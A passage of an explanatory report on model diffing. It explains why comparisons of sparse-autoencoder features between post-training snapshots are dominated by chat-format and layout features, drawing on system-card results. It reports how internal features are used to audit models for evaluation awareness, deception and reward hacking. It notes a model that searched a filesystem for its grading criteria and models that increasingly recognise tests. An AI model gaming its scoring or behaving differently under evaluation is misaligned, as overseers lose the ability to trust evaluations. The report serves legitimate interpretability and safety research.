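# Reading large feature shifts between model snapshots: why post-training raises surface-level features

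## Features, snapshots and what a comparison measures

Model diffing studies how training changes the inner workings of a neural network. A researcher compares how two versions of the same language model, from before and after some stretch of training, represent the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, suggest that this may be easier than explaining a whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less computing power than the training before it and so should have effects that are limited in scope.

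One common way to compare snapshots is to measure which features became more active. Features are directions inside the model that tend to respond to one recognisable kind of content. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety document published with that model, compares an early version with the final one. The results can look disappointing, because on ordinary chat questions the features that rose most largely concerned the formatting of the chat, including even the colon in "Human:". Whether such a result means anything depends on exactly what the comparison measured.

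### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and those of earlier tokens, and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. The value of the residual stream for one token at one layer is an activation, written x below.

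The individual numbers in x rarely mean anything on their own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) relies on two hypotheses to explain why. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that there are more of these directions than the space has dimensions, which is possible if they only have to be nearly perpendicular to one another. If both are right, each activation is a mixture of a few concepts from a very large set, and the task is to separate them.

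A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to do this. Its encoder computes one number for every feature:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, b_enc holds one offset per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rows act as detectors, as *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts it: the further x points along a row, the larger the number that comes out. That number is the feature activation. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

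x̂ = b_dec + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_F(x) d_F

Each d_i is a decoder vector, the direction that feature i contributes when it is active, and b_dec is a constant. The full set of F features is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active feature, so that a good solution uses few of them; λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes ‖d_i‖, the length of the decoder vector, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every f_i and lengthening every d_i to match. Templeton and colleagues therefore report f_i(x) multiplied by ‖d_i‖ as the feature activation. Ranking features by f_i(x) alone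 would inflate the scores of those with short decoder vectors.

L0 is the number of features with a nonzero activation on a given token. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The average L0 was below 300 in all three, so in the largest dictionary fewer than one feature in a hundred thousand was active on a typical token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A comparison of features misses anything that training changes in the unexplained part, which was up to 35% of the variance.

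Even a small L0 leaves many activations to read. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) point out in *Circuits Updates* that an SAE of this kind returns L0 features for every token, so a 500-token turn at an L0 of 100 would yield 50,000 activations. They add that many of the features are "boring", meaning they concern syntax or specific tokens.

Most writing on snapshots uses the word "feature" for both a learned component and the property of the model that the component may capture. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) calls the component a latent and reserves "feature" for the property. Using one word for both makes it easy to forget that a feature's label is a guess, made by a person or another model, about what the component responds to.

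### Post-training and the chat format

Developers train an assistant in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, mainly through supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called snapshots or checkpoints.

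A comparison can only detect changes that happened between its two snapshots. Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder (an SAE trained on both models at once) to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, so their comparison covers all of post-training. Anthropic started from a snapshot taken early in post-training, so anything that had already changed by then is missing from its list.

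Even after post-training, the model only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains how software flattens a list of messages into one sequence and inserts template tokens, which mark the structure of the chat. One of the guide's examples is a question about the moon and the sun. With the template tokens described in italics, the model receives this:

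> *(user's turn opens)* Which is bigger, the moon or the sun? *(message ends)* *(assistant's turn opens)* The sun. *(message ends)*

These tokens differ from model to model, even between two models fine-tuned from the same base. Many developers use special symbols that appear nowhere else. An older text format described in Anthropic's developer documentation uses ordinary words instead, with two line breaks and "Human:" before the user's turn, and two line breaks and "Assistant:" before the reply. This is why there is a feature for the colon in "Human:".

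Template tokens affect how a chat model behaves. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes the model drastically worse, and that the model may continue the user's message if the input lacks the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

### The basic comparison

The simplest way to compare two snapshots needs one SAE and one set of texts. The researcher runs both snapshots on the texts, collects the activation x for every token at the SAE's layer, and encodes it with the same SAE. For each feature i, the researcher then averages the feature activation over all tokens and subtracts:

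Δ_i = (mean of f_i in the later snapshot) − (mean of f_i in the earlier snapshot)

Sorting the features by Δ_i puts the largest rises at the top. Anthropic did essentially this. It trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot, checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, and published the ten features that rose most on each of six sets of texts.

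A feature shift is the difference between two averages over a specified set of texts, and a different set can produce a different list of features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* makes a related point, that the dictionaries being compared may distribute their activity differently from one context to the next. Text length alone can change the ranking. In an invented example, a colon feature fires on one token of a 200-token chat and rises from 10 to 14, so its mean goes up by 0.02. A topic feature is active on 150 tokens and rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so its mean goes up by 0.075. The topic feature ranks higher, although it grew by only 20% and the colon feature grew by 40%. If the chat has only 10 tokens and the topic feature is active on seven, the colon feature's mean rises by 0.4 and the topic feature's by 0.07, so the colon feature ranks higher.

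The texts also have to be the same for both snapshots. If they include the models' own answers, a feature can rise because the later snapshot wrote something different. Anthropic measured prompts and responses together on most of its misalignment tests, and acknowledges that remarks in the responses about being tested could in principle account for some of the activity. On one set of synthetic scenarios it measured only the prompts, which makes the rises there easier to interpret.

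### What makes a feature surface-level

A surface-level feature responds to the form of text more than to its meaning. Anthropic's lists of risen features supply some contrasting cases:

- "Colon in 'Human:' at conversation starts" responds to one punctuation mark in one position.
- "Colons after JSON field names in schemas" responds to punctuation in JSON, a format for structured data in which a colon separates each field name from its value.
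- "Fake or suspicious content" responds to false statements and invented terms, whatever the wording, and makes output tokens such as "fraud" more likely.

If the labels are accurate, the feature for the colon in "Human:" clearly concerns form, while the one for fake content clearly concerns meaning. The JSON colon feature is harder to classify. Its label suggests that it responds to colons in schemas but not to other colons, so its activation would depend on the kind of document the model is reading. The colon in "Human:" also carries some meaning, though less, because it signals that a person is about to speak. The difference between form and meaning is therefore one of degree.

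*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a feature is surface-level or high-level by showing a language model judge ten texts that strongly activate it. The judge labels the feature surface-level if a single rule about form, such as an exact token, fixed phrase, punctuation, markup or local syntax, explains at least eight of the texts. It labels the feature high-level if one coherent concept is the best explanation for at least six and no surface rule is sufficient. Of 1,000 features drawn at random from a standard SAE on a base model, 17.2% were labelled high-level. The rest were not all surface-level, because they include features for which the judge found no rule at all. Ten features picked at random from that SAE would include one or two high-level ones, so a list of risen features dominated by form is less surprising.

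The rubric counts named entities as surface rules, which makes some features awkward to classify. The best-known feature in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and nearly all of its strongest activations are references to the bridge by name. But although the researchers trained the dictionary on text alone, the feature also responds to pictures of the bridge, which no rule about spelling can explain.

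Another possible criterion is how long a feature stays active. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) gives the example of a sentence about photosynthesis, where a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a feature for a capitalised first word fires once. This is a good rule of thumb, though a feature for the layout of a form might well stay active for a page.

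A feature can also seem to track a meaning when it actually tracks a word. "Wait" often signals that a writer is abandoning a plan, but it can also be a request to stand by a door. Wang and colleagues selected features for backtracking, then tested them on passages that kept the change of plan without the usual cue words. The features from ordinary token-by-token SAEs detected under 5% of these passages.

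### What a rise might mean

Suppose the colon feature tops the list. Its rise may reflect a measurement artefact, a change in the model's internal response to form, or a change that also shows in behaviour. These can occur together, and the ranking alone does not distinguish them.

A *measurement artefact* is a rise that comes from the instrument or the scale. Minder and colleagues observed that activation vectors were longer in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version. If every vector grew by 10%, a feature whose encoder row contributes 5 and whose offset is −1 would go from 4 to 4.5, a rise of 12.5%. Every other active feature with a negative offset would also rise by more than 10%. The growth would be real, but it wouldn't show a change specific to colons.

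The dictionary may also fit one snapshot better than the other. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports an SAE that fitted the final snapshot of Pythia-160M, a small open model, but failed on early ones. That study concerned the weights that convert activations into token predictions, and its snapshots came from pretraining, where a model changes far more than in post-training. The result is therefore a reason for caution about post-training comparisons, but not direct evidence against them. Anthropic's check on reconstruction error and sparsity addresses this problem, though averages over a whole dictionary could stay stable even if one feature fitted poorly.

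If the rise remains after such checks, the later snapshot has a *changed internal response to form*, meaning that its activation at the colon contains more of the feature's direction than the earlier snapshot's. This may be interesting, but it doesn't show whether the output changed, because later layers may not use the extra activity or may cancel it.

A *behavioural change* is a difference in what the model outputs or does on the same inputs. Establishing one requires comparing outputs, and attributing it to the feature requires an intervention such as steering, which adds or subtracts the feature's vector while the model runs. Behaviour can change without a change in substance, as when the earlier snapshot answers in paragraphs and the later one gives the same facts under headings and bullet points. The term "surface-level" describes what a feature responds to, not whether users would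 notice the shift.

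## What published snapshot comparisons have found

The fullest published list of features that rose between snapshots comes from the comparison Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. The company's other alignment tests recorded the model's behavior, and it worried that such tests might miss misalignment in a more capable model. Nobody chose the features in advance, so a feature for a punctuation mark could top the list as easily as a feature for deception.

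### How Anthropic compared the Sonnet 4.5 snapshots

For both the early and the final snapshot, Anthropic averaged each feature over the tokens of eight sets of texts.

| Set of texts | Contents | Text measured |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Honeypots | Generated scenarios that give the model, acting as an agent, a chance to do something bad for a misaligned motive | Prompts only |
| Blackmail Suite | Scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone | Prompts and responses |
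| Research Sabotage | Scenarios that test whether the model sabotages research | Prompts and responses |
| Financial Crimes | Scenarios about financial crime | Prompts and responses |
| Sycophancy Eval | Handwritten prompts that test whether the model flatters or gives in to the user | Not specified |
| Opinion Elicitation | Handwritten questions about the model's views of itself, humans and society | Not specified |
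| Pretraining Documents | Randomly chosen documents, used mainly as a control | Not specified |
| Random Chat Questions | Generic questions written by a language model, used mainly as a control | Not specified |

The lists of features that rose on the sycophancy prompts and on the random chats both include one for the "A:" that opens the assistant's turn. The texts therefore probably ran at least that far, though this doesn't show whether an answer followed.

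Anthropic notes that the honeypots closely resemble scenarios it used in training, so the final model's training may have included many similar texts. A rise on this set could partly reflect familiarity with such scenarios.

The six published top-ten lists leave out the opinion questions and the pretraining documents. Each entry gives only a rank and a short label, and the researchers plotted the size of the rise for only four selected features. A ranking has a top ten even when almost nothing has changed, so readers can't tell from rank alone whether the rises were large, or whether the first feature rose twenty times as much as the tenth or hardly more.

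### How many of the risen features are surface-level

The six lists have 60 entries in total. Anthropic did not sort these into form and meaning, so the counts below are this report's interpretation of its labels. A label counts as surface-level if a simple program could find what it names by matching characters or positions. That includes word fragments, punctuation, code syntax, layout, scripts and positions in the chat format, but not topics, tones, genres or intentions. A few labels combine form and meaning and have their own column.

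| Set of texts | Surface-level | Mixed | Surface-level entries, with their ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Chat Questions | 8 | 2 | Openings of user messages (1), colon in "Human:" (2), fragments of technical terms (3), colons after "H:" or "Human:" (4), first words of user messages (5 and 6), "A:" marker (7), question words that open a query (10) |
| Research Sabotage | 6 | 1 | Document formatting (2 and 7), JSON colons (4), word fragments (5), C# syntax (6), measurements in parentheses (10) |
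| Synthetic Honeypots | 4 | 1 | Word fragments (3), document formatting (4), JSON colons (6), JavaScript syntax (10) |
| Sycophancy Eval | 4 | 1 | Openings of user messages (3), colon in "Human:" (5), word fragments and formatting boundaries (8), colon after "A:" (9) |
| Financial Crimes | 3 | 1 | JSON colons (4), technical formatting (6), Japanese characters and certain English words (10) |
| Blackmail Suite | 1 | 0 | Formatting of formal text and conversations (3) |

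On this reading, 26 of the 60 entries are surface-level, or 32 counting the mixed ones. Nearly all the entries for the random chats are surface-level, compared with more than half for research sabotage and only one for blackmail. Across the four misalignment sets, 14 of the 40 entries are surface-level, or 17 counting the mixed ones.

Some of these classifications are debatable. "End of polite requests and grateful messages" is mixed because it names both a position and a tone. "Machine-generated text" counts as meaning here because it concerns where a text came from, but the feature also activates on boilerplate and nonsense, and it promotes the output token "lorem", the first word of a common placeholder text. Counting it as form would add one to the form counts for the honeypots, blackmail and research sabotage. The random chats would still be far ahead of most of the other sets.

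The labels are a bigger source of uncertainty. A language model wrote most of them, and people rewrote only those of select features. Five features in the lists have a label written by a person: fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, rationalism and AI safety, and sexual roleplay. None of these is surface-level under the criterion above, so all 26 surface-level entries have automatic labels. If a person looked closely at a feature labelled "word fragments and partial tokens", they might find that it responds to fragments of something quite specific.

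In Wang and colleagues' random sample, fewer than one feature in five was high-level, whereas 23 of the 40 labels on the four misalignment sets name a topic, tone, genre or intention. This gives no reason to think that the misalignment sets contain unusually many surface-level features, and if anything they contain few. The comparison is loose, because the models, dictionaries and criteria all differ, and automatic labels may make features sound more meaningful than they are.

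### The two controls

The list for the random chats supports Anthropic's reading that the large changes there mostly represented chat formatting. Nine of the ten labels concern how a conversation is laid out or how a request opens, and the tenth covers fragments of mathematical and technical terms.

Those nine features probably reflect fewer than nine separate changes. Six of the labels describe almost the same spot, the first few tokens of the user's turn: the opening of the message, the colon in "Human:", colons after "H:" or "Human:", the first word of the message, the first word after "H:", and question words that start a query. If post-training changed how the model represents the start of a user's message, that one change could raise all six. A top-ten list can therefore make a single shift look like a pattern across the whole model.

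By contrast, Anthropic observed minimal change on the pretraining documents, using the same SAE and the same two snapshots. This counts against one of the measurement artefacts described earlier, a general lengthening of the activation vectors, because that would have raised features on these documents too.

The control is much less informative about the colon feature. Ordinary documents rarely contain "Human:" where a chat would have it, so the feature has few chances to activate in either snapshot. An artefact confined to template tokens would show up only in the chats. Together, the two controls show that the change was concentrated in chat-like text.

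### Fake content and JSON colons in the same lists

The result that Anthropic found most notable concerned the misalignment tests, where several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. It singled out four features. Besides the one for fake or suspicious content, they were:

- fictional content and entities, which makes the output token "fictional" more likely;
- machine-generated text;
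- rationalism and AI safety, which activates on text about the Rationalist movement, related websites such as LessWrong, and discussions of AI safety.

All four features activate on the opening of one blackmail scenario, which the model receives as a series of emails. Anthropic's interpretation is that the final model represents such scenarios as artificial more strongly than the early snapshot did. The best evidence for this is the honeypot measurements, which used only the prompts.

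These features were mixed in with the surface-level ones in the ranking. On the honeypots, fake or suspicious content ranked first, word fragments third, JSON colons sixth and machine-generated text ninth. On research sabotage, fake content ranked first, JSON colons fourth, word fragments fifth and machine-generated text eighth. On financial crimes, fake content ranked third and JSON colons fourth. No single cut-off separates the two kinds of feature across these lists. For example, keeping only the top five on the honeypots would retain word fragments and exclude machine-generated text.

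A feature can be uninformative even when its label is about meaning. The feature that rose most on the financial crimes set was labeled as sexual roleplay, and it also ranked fourth on blackmail and ninth on research sabotage. A person had checked the label, but the feature's connection to financial crime is unclear, and Anthropic's discussion of the comparison doesn't address it. The feature may respond to roleplay in general, which would make the label too narrow, but we can't tell from the ranking.

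The fake-content features stood out because other evidence pointed the same way. Anthropic had already seen the model mention more and more often, as training went on, that it was being tested. It also compared models through their outputs, with a method called logit diff amplification. Logits are the scores from which a model derives the probability of each possible next token. The method exaggerates the difference between two models' scores:

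amplified = later + α × (later − earlier)

With α = 0 this is the later model, and with α = 1 the gap between the two is twice its normal size. On the honeypots, amplification made the model point out that it was being tested more often, and in many cases sooner. The published curve uses Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, as the earlier one, so it doesn't isolate what happened between the two snapshots. It is still a second line of evidence. Anthropic also ran experiments that inhibited internal representations of being evaluated, but it reports nothing comparable for the colon features.

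Behavioural tests also gave some support to the sycophancy list. Features for explanatory language and encyclopedic content ranked first and fourth, and Anthropic connects them with tests in which the model had become less sycophantic. It suggests that the model may have learned to explain facts instead of reliably agreeing with users. That is plausible, but the second-ranked feature, "Helpful, accommodating assistant responses", fits this explanation less well.

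Surface-level features also take up places in the published lists, which show only ten features per set. In the research sabotage set, six of the ten were features of form. A deception feature ranked eleventh would not appear. Anthropic reports that its analysis of changing features found none related to deception or secrecy, and adds that the experiments were far from airtight. The absence of such features from the published lists is weak evidence that none rose, and it is weakest for the sets where features of form took the most places.

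Anthropic describes only the most notable features that fell, not the full list. On the honeypots, these were a feature for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI personas and another for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. A feature for AI self-reflection fell on the opinion questions. Anthropic takes the first two as a sign that the model's alignment had really improved. Without a full list, we don't know whether features of form also fell, so we can't count the features that fell in the same way as those that rose.

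### Selected lists in the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported the same kind of comparison. The researchers manually inspected the ten features that rose most between several post-training snapshots. They published examples of only the "more notable and interpretable" ones, each with its rank in a comparison between an early snapshot and the final model.

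| Evaluation | Printed features that rose, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Cooperation with User Deception | Prompt injection override commands (2), attempts at prompt injection and instruction override (3) |
| Sycophancy Prompts | AI hedging (2), scientific explanations for paranormal phenomena (10) |
| Research Sabotage | Storytelling prose (8) |
| Framing for Crimes | Storytelling prose (2) |
| Blackmail | Storytelling prose (2) |

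None of the seven features in the published table is surface-level, but the table covers only seven of the 50 places in the five top-ten lists. Features for colons and word fragments may still be among the other 43. Depending on what those 43 are, the share of surface-level features could be anywhere from zero to 86%.

The top-ranked feature is missing for all five evaluations, and for all four in the companion table of falling features, which has 11 entries. Readers therefore never learn which feature moved most in any of the nine rankings. The missing features may have been formatting, something the researchers couldn't interpret, or something they could interpret but found uninteresting. Each possibility would have different implications for how well the method works.

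There is a reasonable case for reporting only some of the features. A system card is a safety document for a wide audience, and most readers would learn very little from a column of labels about punctuation. The researchers also looked at all ten features before selecting. But a feature was more likely to be selected if someone could think of an explanation for it, and the table doesn't show how many features had none.

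The interpretations in the card are tentative. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.5 may have learned to decline requests to deceive users by treating them like prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack the model. The two features behind this reading ranked second and third, among the largest changes on that evaluation. On the three agentic misalignment tests, various features for harmful content fell while the storytelling feature rose, and Anthropic calls the significance of this unclear.

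The tables also have no rows for random chats or pretraining documents. The clearest finding about form in the Sonnet 4.5 comparison came from the random chats, so the Opus 4.5 results can't confirm or contradict it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, gives still less to count. It again shows notable and interpretable examples from a manual inspection, this time without ranks. Three groups of features moved:

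- On the agentic misalignment prompts, features for AIs in science fiction and for AIs explaining their own nature fell.
- On training environments and evaluations that test honesty, features for uncertainty, misinformation and factual accuracy rose.
- On the sycophancy transcripts, features for scepticism about supernatural claims rose.

A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content also rose across many kinds of transcript, and Anthropic does not explain the increase. Overall, the company saw no particularly concerning patterns and found many of the shifts consistent with its intended improvements. It contrasts this with Sonnet 4.5, where it says the same analysis revealed a dramatic increase in evaluation awareness. The Sonnet 4.5 feature lists alone do not support so strong a description. They showed features for fake, fictional and machine-generated text, which Anthropic interpreted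 as evaluation awareness after combining them with other evidence.

One result recurs on sycophancy tests. A feature related to scientific explanations of the paranormal rose in Opus 4.5, and features for scepticism about the supernatural rose in Opus 4.6. Anthropic's explanation is that these tests often check whether the model agrees with unsupported claims. Because the two models shifted in similar ways on similar texts, either result is less likely to be a fluke. When a shift appears in a selected list for one model but not another, the selection alone could explain the difference.

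### What later cards use instead

Later system cards move away from this kind of ranking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, have no separate section on model diffing. Both have a section called "White-box analyses of model internals", in the part of the alignment assessment on the assessment's own reliability. Two slightly earlier cards show the kind of method that replaced the ranking.

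The researchers started from concepts when they studied Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes an automated pipeline that built pairs of contrasting texts for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, and used them to find matching SAE features. The researchers added some features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts. They then sampled transcripts from post-training at intervals and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, such as the model merely reading about the concept. People reviewed the most concerning of the remaining groups.

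In one of the episodes this procedure found, a feature for strategic manipulation activated while the model searched a filesystem for files on how its task would be scored, and the model found the grading criteria. The procedure would never include a colon feature, because nobody would put it on the list of concepts. But it also misses important features that nobody thought of, and finding unexpected features was the original reason for ranking all of them.

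Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its pretrained base model as part of an investigation of destructive actions. Both models read the same text, and the researchers measured directions for emotions and character traits. The emotion directions were mostly similar in the two models, but those for traits linked to rigour were more active in Mythos Preview. The researchers also had difficulty finding a clear correlation between how far an SAE feature's activation shifted over post-training and how strongly the feature affected behaviour. If that holds more widely, ranking features by shift is a poor way to find the causes of a change in behaviour, whether the top features concern form or meaning.

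Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) uses the same lighter method as the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The researchers computed three directions from contrasting prompts. One is the difference between the model's activations on a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and on a similar sentence about an AI having a conversation. They sampled 300 tokens from the assistant's turns in each transcript, took the highest score on each direction and averaged the three scores. They then calculated how often a test transcript scored higher than a transcript of real use.

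The scores best separated fully synthetic scenarios from real sessions, but could not separate real sessions from scenarios built from those sessions. The samples came only from the assistant's turns, so the opening of the user's turn did not directly affect the scores. The measurement describes how well the finished model distinguishes tests from real use, but it can't show what post-training changed because it doesn't include an earlier snapshot.

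## Why post-training raises surface-level features

Anthropic's system cards report that features for colons, message openings and layout rose, but they don't explain why. Four explanations have some evidence: all the training examples share a chat format, template tokens carry information the model needs, rewards favour certain layouts, and the words whose probabilities change most are often stylistic. More than one could be true, but they predict rises at different places in a conversation, so Anthropic's lists fit some of them better than others.

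### A format that every example shares

In supervised fine-tuning, the training software computes a gradient for each example. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving the direction and size of the change that would make the example's answer more likely. The software adds up the gradients from a batch and adjusts the weights accordingly. Changes that help on every example add up, while changes that help on some examples and hurt on others partly cancel.

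In the invented batch below, each column stands for a group of weights and each number for the change that one example calls for.

| Training example | Reading role markers | Chemistry | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why acids taste sour | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Whether to salt pasta water | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| A quick recipe for soup | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| How to store bread | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **4** | **1** | **−1** |

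The chemistry numbers differ in sign because the answer about acids needs more chemistry than the model would have given, and the answer about pasta needs less. On the acid question, the chemistry change is three times the size of the role-marker change, but in the sum, the role-marker change is four times the size of either of the other two changes.

The same thing happens at larger scale. Write each gradient as g_k = s + t_k, where s is the part that all examples share and t_k is the part specific to example k. Over N examples the sum is

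N s + (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_N)

If the specific parts point in unrelated directions and each has length τ, their sum is about τ√N long, while the shared part grows in proportion to N. If τ is five times the length of s, the specific part is five times as large as the shared part on a single example, half as large over 100 examples, and a twentieth as large over 10,000.

Post-training can affect the activations at the colon in "Human:" even though developers usually train the model to predict only the assistant's tokens. The model uses activations at earlier positions to predict those tokens, so the gradient also reaches the weights that process the user's turn.

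If the argument is right, a model should learn form early and from few examples. Two studies fit this prediction. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) analysed errors on mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions, and found that style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 training examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a small amount of supervision on form alone was enough to teach OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the required structure, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

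Neither result establishes the mechanism. A model might learn formatting quickly just because formatting is simple, whether or not the gradients for different topics cancel. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring the gradients.

A shared gradient implies that the weights for reading role markers will change, but not that a particular feature will become more active. Training could equally change how later layers use the feature. Post-training examples also have more in common than their form. If nearly all the answers are polite and helpful, the same sum would strengthen features for politeness and helpfulness. One of the features that rose most on Anthropic's sycophancy prompts was labelled "Helpful, accommodating assistant responses".

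Timing is a bigger problem for this argument. If a hundred examples are enough to teach a format, the model should already have known its chat format when Anthropic saved the early post-training snapshot. The shared part of the gradient shrinks as the model's errors on it shrink, so the argument fits a comparison between a base model and a finished one better than one between two post-training snapshots. Later training might still strengthen chat-format features, but something other than learning the format would have to cause this.

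### What template tokens carry

Another reason template tokens could matter is that the model uses them to keep track of the conversation. The model can tell from a role marker whether the text that follows is a request to answer or an answer to continue. The tokens that open the assistant's turn come after the whole user message and just before the reply, so every token of the reply can attend to the activations there. This makes these positions a convenient place to store a decision about what kind of answer to give. They are also in the same place in every chat, and the marker has little meaning of its own to represent.

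The best evidence comes from Minder and colleagues, whose crosscoder gives each feature separate decoder vectors for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. If the base vector has nearly zero length, the feature contributes almost nothing to reconstructing the base model's activations, and the researchers count it as chat-only. They found 134 chat-only features using a type of crosscoder that produces few false ones. Of these, 40% activated mainly on template tokens, which make up only a small part of an ordinary conversation.

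The researchers also tested whether the activations at these tokens affect the output. They ran the base and chat models on 512 chats with answers written by the chat model. At the chat model's middle layer, they kept its own activations at template tokens and replaced the rest with the base model's. The later layers then made predictions from this mixture. The researchers compared these with the chat model's normal predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

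The divergence was 0.239 over the full response and 0.507 over nine tokens near its start. For comparison, the researchers started from the base activations everywhere and added about 1,600 of the most chat-specific crosscoder features. On the early tokens, this closed half the gap between using base activations and using the chat model's own. Keeping the chat activations only at template tokens worked as well or slightly better. Some of the gap remained, so template tokens don't account for all of the chat model's behaviour.

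For this one small model, the experiment shows that information at template tokens affects the answer. It doesn't show that the information concerns form, because the researchers kept the whole activation at those tokens. A feature that activates only on the marker before the reply might look like a punctuation feature but actually track whether the user's request is dangerous.

This explanation fits some of the features Anthropic found had risen better than others. It suits the "A:" marker, which comes after the user's complete message. The colon in "Human:" comes before the message, so the activation there can't summarise the user's question. It can represent whose turn is starting and anything from instructions placed before the conversation. Features for the first word of the user's message are nearly as limited, because the model has read only that word of the message.

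Minder and colleagues also compared pairs of models that had both already been post-trained. One pair was Gemma's chat version and a version trained further on medical text. The other was a small reasoning model and a version with longer reinforcement learning. By the same measure, their crosscoder found no features exclusive to the later model in either pair. The 134 chat-only features may therefore be a poor guide to changes between two post-training snapshots, where most of the change may be in how strongly existing features activate. However, crosscoders of this type are biased towards features that both models share, so they may miss small additions.

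Template tokens can also make a comparison harder to read. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) applied a base-model SAE to Gemma's chat version and looked for features that had become more active. They couldn't interpret the results, and they list interference from template tokens as one of several possible reasons.

### Rewards that favour lists and bold text

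Reinforcement learning can push a model towards particular layouts even if nobody intends it. Developers often collect pairs of answers and ask people, or another model, which one is better. They then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict the choices:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose people choose the version with bold text 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. The reward model fits these choices best by giving bold text a bonus of about 0.4. The assistant is then trained to get high scores from the reward model, and adding bold text earns the bonus on almost any question. A 60–40 preference among raters can therefore produce an assistant that uses bold text nearly all the time, unless another part of the training counteracts this.

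Researchers first observed this kind of amplification with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier work in which longer answers were slightly over-represented among those raters chose, and training on human feedback made that skew much larger. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) extends the list to paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. It measures all of these with simple counts, such as the number of asterisks that mark bold text.

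A reward model may learn to prefer a format from very little biased data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added false preferences to a clean dataset. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the label favoured a bold answer over an identical plain one, and in another 1.4% it favoured a list. A standard reward model trained on this data scored the bold version higher 89.0% of the time and the list higher 92.5% of the time, where an unbiased model would be near 50%. Because the researchers planted the bias, these figures show how easily a reward model picks up a preference for format, but they don't measure how strong that preference is in ordinary reward models.

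*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Four models chose the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two people who judged a sample of 30 pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, but the sample is too small to rule out that people have no preference. The models weren't acting as reward models, but a developer who trained an assistant on their verdicts would pass the preference on to it.

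People sometimes choose the plainer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test for reward models from such cases in a large collection of human votes. In each pair, the voter rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markdown. A reward model that relies on length and layout will get these pairs wrong, even if it agrees with people on most other pairs.

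The evidence so far concerns scores and outputs, but in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) looked at features. They froze the weights of two chat versions of Gemma 2 and trained a small adapter network that could only raise or lower SAE features at one layer. They trained the adapter on a standard set of preferences between answers, then sorted the features by label. Style features included those for list formatting, markdown and punctuation, and alignment features included those for ethics, safety and honesty.

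In the 2-billion-parameter model, style features rose from 19% of active features before the adapter to about 50% with it. In the 9-billion-parameter model, they rose from 12% to about 42%. The share of alignment features fell by 44% in the smaller model and 54% in the larger one. The researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time and measured the preference loss, which is lower when the model fits the preferences better.

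| Model | No adapter | Full adapter | Adapter without alignment features | Adapter without style features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
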